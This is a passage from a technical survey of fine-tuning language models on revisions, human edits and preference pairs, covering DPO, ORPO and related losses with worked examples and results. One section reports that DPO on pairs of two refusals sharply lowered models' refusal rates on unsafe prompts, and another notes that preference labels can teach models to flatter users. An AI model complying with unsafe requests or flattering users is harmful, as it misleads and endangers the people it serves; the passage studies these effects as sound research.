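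This may happen because the model sees the robot's last several states and actions as well as the target, and a sequence of clumsy movements already shows what kind of record it comes from. The model can then predict the next action well without using the target. Similarly, a language model may be able to infer an answer's quality from its opening lines, in which case the label would have the most influence on the first few tokens.

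Yang and Zhang's remedy trains a second network to estimate the future reward of each action. It then raises or lowers the target by a random amount and compares the actions the model would take under the original and changed targets. If the higher target leads to the action with the lower estimated reward, the loss adds a penalty. Earlier methods had pushed the model toward the highest-valued action whatever the target, which improved its best scores but made it ignore the target even more. Yang and Zhang report that their method tracks the target more closely and still gets competitive scores. But it needs a reliable estimate of future reward, and conditional fine-tuning had been attractive partly because it could be trained without one.

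## Training on revised responses and human edits, from 2022

Free-form comments did not work as labels in ALT, but a developer can also use them to revise answers before fine-tuning. The model answers a prompt, a person or another model comments on the answer, and someone rewrites the answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the prompt and the revised response, leaving out the draft and the comment.

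Training on revised responses or human edits uses the ordinary SFT loss, so the extra information can reach the model only through the rewritten text. Self-distillation from critiques, a method from 2026, skips the rewriting and uses the critique directly in training.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) called the loop imitation learning from language feedback and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts.

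1. A model summarises a post, and an annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming in free text.
2. A 175-billion-parameter model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new versions, called refinements.
3. The same model judges whether each refinement takes up the comment. Scheurer and colleagues put this to it as a yes-or-no question in five wordings and keep the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".
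4. GPT-3 trains on the post and the chosen refinement.

They derive the method from the same exponential target as reward weighting. Making the exponential as steep as possible leaves only the best of the five refinements, so the method is best-of-n filtering with better candidates. After reading a critique such as "you dropped the carry", a model can produce an answer it would almost never write without the critique, so ordinary filtering would rarely find it.

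This works only if the model can use the comment. To test that, Scheurer and colleagues gave models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2% and the 1-billion-parameter version 1.7%. They concluded that only the largest models could use feedback. Smaller models have since learned to do so with training (see the results on edit models below).

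Human raters then compared each model's summaries with summaries the annotators had written. With 5,000 training examples, the model trained on refinements won 31.3% of comparisons, the one trained on human summaries 28.9%, and the one trained on the original drafts 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the refinement model's lead over the human-summary model is no larger than its uncertainty, although the refinement model also led at the two smaller training sizes.

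Raters preferred the refinement to the draft in 59.4% of cases when the model refined it without a comment, 63.9% when the model had the comment, and 69.1% with selection among five refinements. The comment made a larger difference to how often refinements corrected the main shortcoming, which was 30.8% of the time without the comment and 49.6% with it.

The selection step did worse than picking the longest refinement. The refinement it chose beat a random one in 56.0% of comparisons, while the longest refinement won 65.0%.

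### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used the model's own critiques in place of human comments. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They started with a model already trained to be helpful, which also helped with harmful requests. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then give the model a fixed instruction to identify how its reply was harmful, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They give it a second instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk.

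Because the rewritten reply has the same format as the first, the model can repeat the cycle. Each round used a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, which emphasise different kinds of harm. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, about three-quarters of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round. To preserve helpfulness, they also included the helpful model's replies to 135,296 ordinary prompts in the training data.

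Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful model but also less helpful. A model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did better on both. Bai and colleagues intended this stage mainly to reduce the exploration needed in the reinforcement learning that followed.

The first revision removed most of the harm. A reward model trained on human judgments scored each later revision as slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable on harmful prompts, because declining to explain how to break into a network is less helpful to the person who asked.

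When Bai and colleagues skipped the critiques and asked directly for a rewrite, small models' revisions were more harmful, but large models did almost as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions still improved on the drafts. Most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to remove harmful content. Scheurer and colleagues' model similarly improved many summaries without being given a comment.

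### What gets lost with the draft

Both methods discard the draft and the comment before training. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this wastes information. For each of 1,000 prompts, annotators critiqued an answer and then revised it to follow the critique. One model trained on the revisions alone, another on the draft followed by the revision, and a third on the draft, the critique and the revision. When tested, each model wrote the same parts in the same order as in its training examples, and human raters compared the final answers.

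The model that wrote a draft first won 58.5% of comparisons against the revision-only model, and the model that also wrote a critique won 64.0%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training data, because the longer formats also let the model work on an answer two or three times before anyone judges it.

### Word-level signals from the difference

A developer can also use the draft without having the model write it. The developer compares the draft with the revision word by word, then treats the words the reviser deleted as negative examples and the words the reviser added as demonstrations.

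Two methods from 2023 do this. FIGA, from Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, trains on the added words with weight 1, ignores the kept words, and applies negated log-likelihood with weight 0.5 to the deleted ones. It penalises a deleted word only if the model gives it a probability above about 0.55. SALT, from Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, uses the ordinary loss on both kept and added words and the unlikelihood loss on deleted ones. (Their printed formula puts the penalty on added words too, but their description and experiments don't.)

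Yao and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a draft clinical note, "patient takes one aspirin daily", which a user changes to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Their alignment matches "patient" and "aspirin" and marks every other word as changed. The probabilities in the table are invented. The other columns show how strongly each method pushes the word's logit up or down, with all SALT weights set to 1.

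| Word | Status | Probability | SFT on the revision | FIGA | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft:** patient | kept | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| takes | deleted | 0.70 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.70 |
| one | deleted | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| aspirin | kept | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
| daily | deleted | 0.60 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| **Revision:** patient | kept | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| doesn't | added | 0.05 | +0.95 | +0.95 | +0.95 |
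| want | added | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| to | added | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| take | added | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| aspirin | kept | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

The mistake is "takes", and "one" and "daily" are wrong only because they follow it. SALT penalises all three because alignment finds the words that changed, whether or not they caused the error.

Guo and colleagues built their data from 17,333 prompts on which a 7-billion-parameter model had done badly. ChatGPT revised each of the model's responses with as few changes as possible, guided by a good reference answer. The researchers averaged seven scores, covering knowledge, truthfulness, bias and the quality of open-ended replies.

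| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 |
| Plain SFT | 31.1 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| FIGA with no penalty on deleted words | 34.2 |
| FIGA with a penalty on every deleted word | 28.1 |
| FIGA with a penalty only on improbable deleted words | 29.3 |

FIGA's penalty raises the score by 0.7 points when it applies only to words the model was confident in, but lowers it by six when it applies regardless of confidence. FIGA therefore uses a threshold to exempt improbable tokens, on which negated log-likelihood pushes hardest. About three-quarters of FIGA's lead over plain SFT comes from one test, TruthfulQA, where FIGA scored 42.0 and plain SFT 22.0.

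Yao and colleagues trained on 1,279 real edits that doctors and scribes had made to draft notes in their daily work. They measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words with a reference text. On new edited notes, SFT on the revisions scored 57.8 and SALT scored 58.4. Fine-tuning made the model worse at the notes it had originally trained on, lowering its score from 36.1 to 34.3 with SFT and to 34.8 with SALT. Mixing in some of the original data and applying SALT to it as well raised the scores to 60.4 on the new notes and 36.3 on the old.

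They also counted the words in the notes that users had deleted from or added to the old drafts. SALT's notes contained about 5% fewer deleted words than SFT's notes, but also 7% fewer added words. The result was better for medical terms, with 1% fewer deleted terms and 7% more added ones. The penalty helps a little on this data, and its effect on individual words is hard to predict. Their comparison of SALT with DPO is covered with the other results against preference optimization.

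### Edit models that copy the draft

Some developers train a separate model to revise drafts. It reads a prompt, a draft and comments, and writes the edited answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, collected data for this from more than 7,000 annotators. Some commented on answers, and others edited the answers to follow the comments, producing 14,461 edited answers. After SFT on these, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults, which the human editors had never done.

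Wang and colleagues suspect that the token-level loss is responsible, and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose an edit adds one 15-token sentence to a 300-token draft. The model can predict 300 of the 315 tokens in the edited answer by copying, so learning to copy removes most of the loss. The other 15 tokens are supposed to teach editing, but only the first trains the model to start the new sentence. For the remaining 14, the model only has to continue the annotator's words.

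Greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used, makes this worse. The new sentence might fit in any of ten places, and the model might reasonably give a 20% chance of starting it at each one. Sampling would then leave the draft unchanged only 11% of the time, but greedy decoding would always leave it unchanged, because copying is more probable at every place. A model could avoid this by tracking whether it had made a change yet, since every training example contains one, but that is harder to learn than copying.

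Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to stop the model from copying drafts unchanged. They trained a reward model to prefer a good edit over an unchanged draft, and over an edit that ignored the comments. Benchmark scores barely changed. Arena Hard rose from 86.4 to 87.0, within the margin of error, and AlpacaEval fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, found a similar pattern in models that correct factual errors in summaries. In one setup, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comment on every sentence of a summary and then refine the summary. Half of the training summaries contained no errors, so the correct output for those was a copy. On one test set, only 24% of drafts were free of errors, yet almost every refined summary got the same factuality score as its draft. The model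 may have reworded some summaries without changing their scores, but it was clearly not fixing much.

They then had a separate model find the errors and trained the critic and the refiner only on faulty drafts. With these changes, 14% of summaries scored better than their drafts and 4% scored worse. GPT-4, prompted to do the same job, improved 18% and worsened 2%. So by 2024, a fairly small model could be trained to use comments nearly as well as a very large one.

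Copying is especially harmful in the revision loop because an unchanged "revision" is the same faulty draft, and training on it makes the model more likely to repeat the fault.

### An edit as demonstration, preference and cost

Users of writing and coding assistants edit the model's answers anyway, so the logs already hold revisions that nobody paid for. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each logged edit can serve as three kinds of training signal:

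- a demonstration, if the developer runs SFT on the edited answer
- a preference pair, with the edited answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected
- a cost, equal to the amount of editing, which reinforcement learning can reduce

An answer that the user does not edit counts as a perfect demonstration and has a cost of zero, but as a preference pair it contains no information because the two answers are identical.

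Misra and colleagues assume that edits move answers toward an ideal distribution. If the ideal gives answer B three times the probability of answer A, a user is three times as likely to change A into B as B into A. They also assume that the user has at least some probability $\gamma$ of writing the best answer, whatever the draft. Under these assumptions, they prove that one edit reduces the distance from the ideal to at most $1-\gamma$ times what it was.

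Suppose the model's answers are 0.4 from the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the edited answers are within 0.04 of the ideal, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ they are only guaranteed to be within 0.36. SFT can do no better than imitate the edited answers, so its error bound includes a term for this remaining distance, which more data doesn't reduce.

The bound for DPO has no such term, because a preference pair only requires the edited answer to be better than the draft. But DPO needs more examples when the logged answers poorly cover the range of answers that training might consider. Learning from the cost needs the fewest examples when the cost follows a simple rule and the model's original answers are good often enough.

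Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on writing emails and summaries, with a language model playing the user. The user had hidden preferences, such as a bulleted format, which varied with the type of article. A "strong" user edited for every preference at once, while a "weak" user edited for a few at a time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 or 20,000 edits and always tested it with a strong user. The table shows how much editing its new answers needed relative to their length, so lower is better.

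| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edits | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

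SFT did well on summaries when trained on a strong user's edits but learned almost nothing from a weak user's, as the theory predicts. The gap between strong and weak users was much smaller for emails. DPO did best on emails, but on summaries with a strong user it did worse than no training. It also tended to repeat text until it reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues had to trim repetitions from all outputs.

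They did not run reinforcement learning on the cost because their version of it is impractical to compute. They used the cost only in the last row, where an algorithm tries the trained models on real requests and shifts toward the one whose answers need the least editing. That method had the smallest worst-case gap to the best result, but only narrowly, at 0.159 compared with 0.161 for the combined loss. Real users may edit less systematically than a language model that has been told what to prefer.

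### When a revision teaches more than a fresh answer

Guo and colleagues had both revised drafts and independent reference answers for the same prompts. Training on the references instead of the revisions lowered the average benchmark score from 34.9 to 31.1, with over half of the drop on TruthfulQA. A reward model gave the references a higher average score, 3.94, compared with 1.78 for the revisions and −1.07 for the original drafts. But turning a draft into its reference took about 76 word changes, compared with 39 to turn it into its revision.

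The likely reason is that a revision stays close to what the model would write, so training can focus on correcting the fault. Scheurer and colleagues found some support for this, since GPT-3 assigned higher probability to the refinements than to the human summaries. To their surprise, however, training on refinements moved the model further from its starting point than training on human summaries did.

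Staying close to the model's draft matters even more for methods that penalise deleted words. Yao and colleagues tried treating existing human-written notes as edits of the model's drafts. Real edits changed about 6% of tokens, but these imitation edits changed 46%, so many of the "deleted" words were fine and the human author had just phrased things differently. The researchers had to filter the data to bring the figure down to 19%.

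Revisions are less useful when the draft is very good or very bad. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, which had nothing to fix, and those rated not helpful at all, which needed complete rewriting. A new answer is as good a demonstration as a revision of such an unhelpful draft.

### The reviser's habits

SFT on revisions teaches the model everything in them, including what the reviser changed out of taste. Early in the HelpSteer3 project, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought necessary. Those edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing. Yao and colleagues raise the same concern about doctors' edits, which may correct an error or only reflect one doctor's preferred wording. A developer could use the second kind to personalise the model for that doctor, but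 not to improve it for everyone.

Models that revise answers also tend to make the same kinds of changes repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron 70B, a strong model based on Llama, write several answers to each of about 22,000 prompts. Their feedback and edit models revised the answers, and a reward model picked the best one for each prompt. They then trained three models on the results.

| Model trained | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after | Average reply before, in characters | Average reply after |
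|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 | 1,320 | 3,380 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 | 1,828 | 2,838 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 88.4 | 2,200 | 2,508 |

The gains in the first two rows come largely from imitating a stronger model, and the replies also became much longer. Only Nemotron was trained on improved versions of its own answers, and it gained 3.4 points. Part of that gain probably comes from selection, because picking the best of 16 unrevised Nemotron answers already gave a score of 88.5 without any training.

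## Preference optimization as a loss on chosen and rejected answers, from 2023

A logged edit contains two answers to one prompt. SFT uses only the better one, while preference optimization uses both. Until 2023, developers usually trained a reward model on preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the language model's answers while keeping the language model close to a reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss on the pairs.

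### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

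Nobody knows these rewards, but the formula behind reward weighting expresses them as probabilities. If $\pi^*$ is the distribution that best trades reward against divergence from the reference model, then

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Reward weighting has to approximate $Z$, but DPO does not. $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves the margin

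$$m = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. This is the usual loss for predicting which answer the annotator chose, except that the change in the model's own probabilities since the start of training serves as the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers in each pair from the SFT model that serves as the reference. If the pairs come from another model, they first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference, so that the reference would plausibly write such answers.

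### Two gradients with one weight

The gradient of the loss splits into two parts:

$$\nabla L = \beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\,\Bigl[-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\Bigr]$$

The gradient for the chosen answer is the SFT gradient, and the gradient for the rejected answer is that of its log-likelihood, a loss that has no minimum. Both are multiplied by $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

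Suppose the reference model gives "42" probability 0.2 and "32" probability 0.6, an annotator chose "42", and $\beta = 1$. Before training, the model equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the pair's weight is 0.5. Later the model gives "42" probability 0.6 and "32" probability 0.2. The first probability has tripled and the second has fallen to a third of its original value, so the margin is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and the pair's weight is 0.1, a fifth of what it was before training.

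With a smaller $\beta$, the weight fades later. At $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, a margin of 2.2 requires the log-probabilities to separate by 22. Over a 200-token answer, that takes a change of only 0.11 per token. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the shared weight can make the model degenerate.

If both answers are single tokens, the pushes on all other tokens cancel. In the example, "42" gets a push of +0.5, "32" gets −0.5 and "forty-two" gets none. This is nearly the Cringe loss, except that it uses the annotator's choice instead of an unchecked alternative and adds a reference model.

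### Three ways to push an answer down

The table shows how strongly three losses push down the logit of one rejected token. The DPO values apply when $\beta = 1$, no other token in either answer has changed probability, and the two answers have already diverged, so only the rejected answer contributes to the gradient at this position.

| Token's probability under the reference model | Token's probability now | Unlikelihood | Negated log-likelihood | DPO |
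|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.085 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.010 |
| 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.497 |

As shown earlier, the unlikelihood push fades as a token becomes improbable, unlike the push from negated log-likelihood. DPO's push fades as the token becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, regardless of its initial probability. In the last row, the model would almost never have written the token, yet DPO pushes it down about 80 times as hard as the unlikelihood loss does, because the margin is still zero. This weakness often appears with pairs written by people or other models.

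### Where the freed probability goes

DPO only requires the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers to grow, so both answers can become less likely during training. Several groups had noticed this by 2024. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains it with the "squeezing effect". When a loss lowers one token's probability, softmax moves most of the freed probability to whichever other token was already most likely.

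Suppose that at some point in a rejected answer the model gives "32" a high probability and "23" a low one, and the answer continues with "23". The table shows the effect of applying the rejected half of DPO for one step of size 1, at its starting weight of 0.5.

| Token | Probability before | Push | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "32" | 0.90 | +0.450 | 0.935 |
| "42" | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.034 |
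| "forty-two" | 0.04 | +0.020 | 0.027 |
| "23" (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.495 | 0.004 |

The correct answer "42" loses a third of its probability even though its logit rises, because the logit of "32" rises much more. If "42" were the chosen token at the same point, the chosen half of the loss would cancel the rejected half's effect on the logits of "32" and "forty-two". In longer answers, the chosen and rejected texts soon differ, so the two halves apply after different prefixes and no longer cancel.

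Ren and Sutherland tested the account on small Pythia and Qwen models, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. During SFT, the average log-probability of the chosen answers rose from −130 to −90. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and ChatGPT's rewordings of both all lost probability. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most probable token at every position in each chosen answer. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). They suggest that such sharply peaked predictions may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training, the fault that unlikelihood training was designed to remove.

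Their remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO starts. The rejected answers are then no longer improbable, so DPO does less damage when it lowers their probability. Before DPO, the extra training made the model slightly worse, and ChatGPT preferred its replies to the baseline's in 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3, as a second judge, in 60%. By six epochs, Claude 3's figure had fallen to 54%.

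*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this analysis to explain why DPO often does better on on-policy pairs, whose rejected answers are sampled from the model and so are likely under it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same cause in vision-language models, where squeezing appears when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes a training method that penalises this curvature.

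### When the two answers are too much alike

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that the chosen answer lost probability even when both answers were single tokens, where the pushes on the logits should cancel. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say whether they agreed with a statement, first with SFT on the preferred word and then with DPO on a single prompt. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

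The cause is in how the model computes logits. It multiplies a list of numbers for each token with a list for the text so far and sums the products. Suppose each list had only one number, measuring how affirmative the token or text is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the text's number in the direction of the difference between theirs, which is +0.5. A step of that size raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers those of "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown, so the loss has fallen, but the model is closer to saying "Yes". The example leaves out updates to the tokens' own numbers, which do favour "No".

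This shift in probability is sometimes harmless. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained with "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took a set of unsafe prompts, sampled two replies to each, and marked refusals as better. Because the models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

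These pairs were sampled from the models, so on-policy data does not by itself prevent the problem. Ren and Sutherland's account concerns rejected answers to which the model assigns low probability. Razin and colleagues' account concerns pairs whose two answers the model represents in nearly the same way, and a dataset can have either fault.

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues sum the model's internal vectors over each answer. A pair's score is the inner product of the chosen and rejected sums, minus the inner product of the chosen sum with itself. When they trained on subsets of 512 pairs, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by lost probability. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict this order. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level instead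 of lowering it. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised the rate less.

### ORPO puts SFT and the penalty in one loss

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) add a preference penalty to SFT in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen answers only and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose almost as fast as that of the chosen ones. Chosen and rejected answers share a topic, a format and most of their phrasing, so a model that learns one also learns much of the other. Hong and colleagues cite the unlikelihood penalty as a precedent, but they wanted a penalty that doesn't need a list of bad tokens.

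Let $P$ be the typical probability of a token in an answer, computed as *e* raised to the average log-probability per token. The odds of the answer are $P/(1-P)$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log P(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second resembles DPO's loss, but it compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers instead of how much their probabilities have changed from a reference model. ORPO therefore doesn't need a frozen copy of the model in memory or a separate SFT stage.

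The balance between the terms differs greatly from DPO's. Suppose both answers have $P = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Working out the gradient gives the chosen answer a total weight of 1.1 and the rejected answer a weight of 0.1. If $P$ for the rejected answer falls to 0.1 while the chosen answer stays at 0.5, the weight on the rejected answer drops to 0.011. DPO gives both answers the same weight throughout. ORPO is thus mostly SFT with a weak penalty that fades, which should make it harder for the chosen answer to lose probability. (Hong and colleagues write that a factor of $1/(1-P)$ in the gradient strengthens updates when $P$ is low, but this factor grows with $P$.)

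The first version of AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. On this benchmark, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 48.4% of comparisons after plain SFT and 71.8% after ORPO. The SFT baseline may have been weak, since one epoch of SFT on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave a model whose outputs could not be evaluated.

### What the negative term does over a whole training run

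The squeezing effect describes a single update. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, asked whether such effects add up over a whole run. They trained a model to the end and used its answers to held-out prompts as endpoints. At checkpoints saved along the way, they tested whether the next update would make those endpoints more likely by taking the inner product of two gradients, one from the training loss and one from the loss on the endpoints. A positive result means the update moves the model toward its eventual answers. Because gradients add, they could separately score the part of a loss that raises the probability of answers and the part that lowers it. The scores matched the actual effect of one update almost perfectly.

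They tested four methods:

- Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO. Developers use it to make models forget private or harmful text, and its push fades as the text becomes less likely than under the reference model.
- DPO was tested on a fixed set of preference pairs.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that raises tokens with a positive advantage and lowers those with a negative one, in answers sampled during training.
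- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples answers during training, but computes the advantage by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

| Method and test prompts | Part that raises answers | Part that lowers answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Toward the endpoints throughout |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Toward the endpoints | No clear effect |
| DPO, related prompts from another dataset | Toward them early, away from them later | Away from them early, toward them later |
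| PPO and GRPO | Toward the endpoints throughout | Away from them, roughly cancelling the other part |

Penalties alone can therefore steer a model consistently, but they have a different effect when the loss also contains good answers. On familiar prompts, DPO steers the model mostly through the chosen answers. The rejected answers matter on new prompts, and only late in training. Wang and colleagues think the penalties in PPO and GRPO keep the model exploring by pulling it back from answers it already tends to give, but they acknowledge that the scores can't show whether this exploration finds anything better.

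The endpoints are the answers the model ended up with, good or bad, so moving away from them could help or hurt. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed each half of DPO during the phase when it pushed away from the endpoints. Win rates fell in both cases, which suggests that the opposing half usefully restrains the other. They also built a version of DPO that shifts weight from the chosen half to the rejected half as training proceeds, and it beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval for every model they tried. This seems to conflict with the removal test, because the shift weakens each half in the phase where removing it did harm, but weakening a half may help even when removing it completely does not.

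### Can a model learn from rejections alone?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes the most general case for negative training. Cheng argues that "which answer is better?" has no stable answer, because it depends on who is asking, what they know and how they weigh accuracy against tone or length. An annotator who must reduce all this to one choice may fall back on surface features, such as whether the reply agrees with the user, and the model learns to flatter. The question "what is wrong with this answer?" often has a definite answer that someone can check. Cheng also argues that prohibitions accumulate. Each one rules out some answers and never readmits any that an earlier one ruled out, so after enough of them almost any remaining answer is acceptable.

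Cheng's essay relies on earlier results and presents no new experiments. The most striking result is from a 2025 method that penalised wrong mathematical reasoning, gave no reward for correct reasoning, and matched PPO. The essay's other evidence is less clearly about negative examples alone. KTO, which Cheng counts in support, trains on answers marked desirable as well as undesirable. Constitutional AI in effect does the same, because its supervised stage uses rewritten answers as demonstrations.

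The weakest step is the claim that prohibitions never reopen a closed region. It holds for a written list of rules, but a language model stores all its behaviour in shared weights, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. Training against "Never" made "Yes" more likely, and training against the worse of two refusals led to compliance with unsafe requests. Penalties alone work when the model's most likely remaining answers are mostly right. In the squeezing example, they would have helped if the most likely one had been "42", but it was "32". This may be why penalties do well for mathematical models that already solve many problems. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe preference training on fixed data as reshaping what a model can already do.

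Cheng accepts a narrower version of the thesis, with negative training for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, and preferences for the rest, because helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

### Plausible wrong answers as rejected examples

Some rejected answers also teach a model more than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual rejected answers in mathematics are too easy to tell from correct ones, so the model learns mainly to avoid obvious flaws. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reversed reward to produce convincing mistakes. The reward was highest for a well-formatted solution with a wrong final answer, with a bonus if a reward model and a language-model judge rated the reasoning as good. The model lost a point for bad formatting, because otherwise it could have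 counted as "wrong" just by leaving the answer out.

The resulting mistakes were mostly false facts or misapplied theorems inside a coherent argument, while ordinary wrong solutions more often contained visible breaks in logic. In one example, the reward model scored a convincing mistake at 3.34 and the correct solution at 3.21.

Di and colleagues then ran DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning. The chosen answers were each model's own correct solutions, and only the source of the rejected answers varied. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two science benchmarks. The paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight, so the averages here are recomputed.

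| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | DPO, mistakes from a generator trained with a language-model judge | DPO, plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1% | 44.4% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 27.4% | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Plausible mistakes were the only kind that improved all three models, but the gains were between 0.3 and 0.6 points, well below the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The 7-billion-parameter model's entire gain came from one set of school science questions, and its total over the other six benchmarks fell slightly. The stronger result is that ordinary wrong solutions made every model worse.

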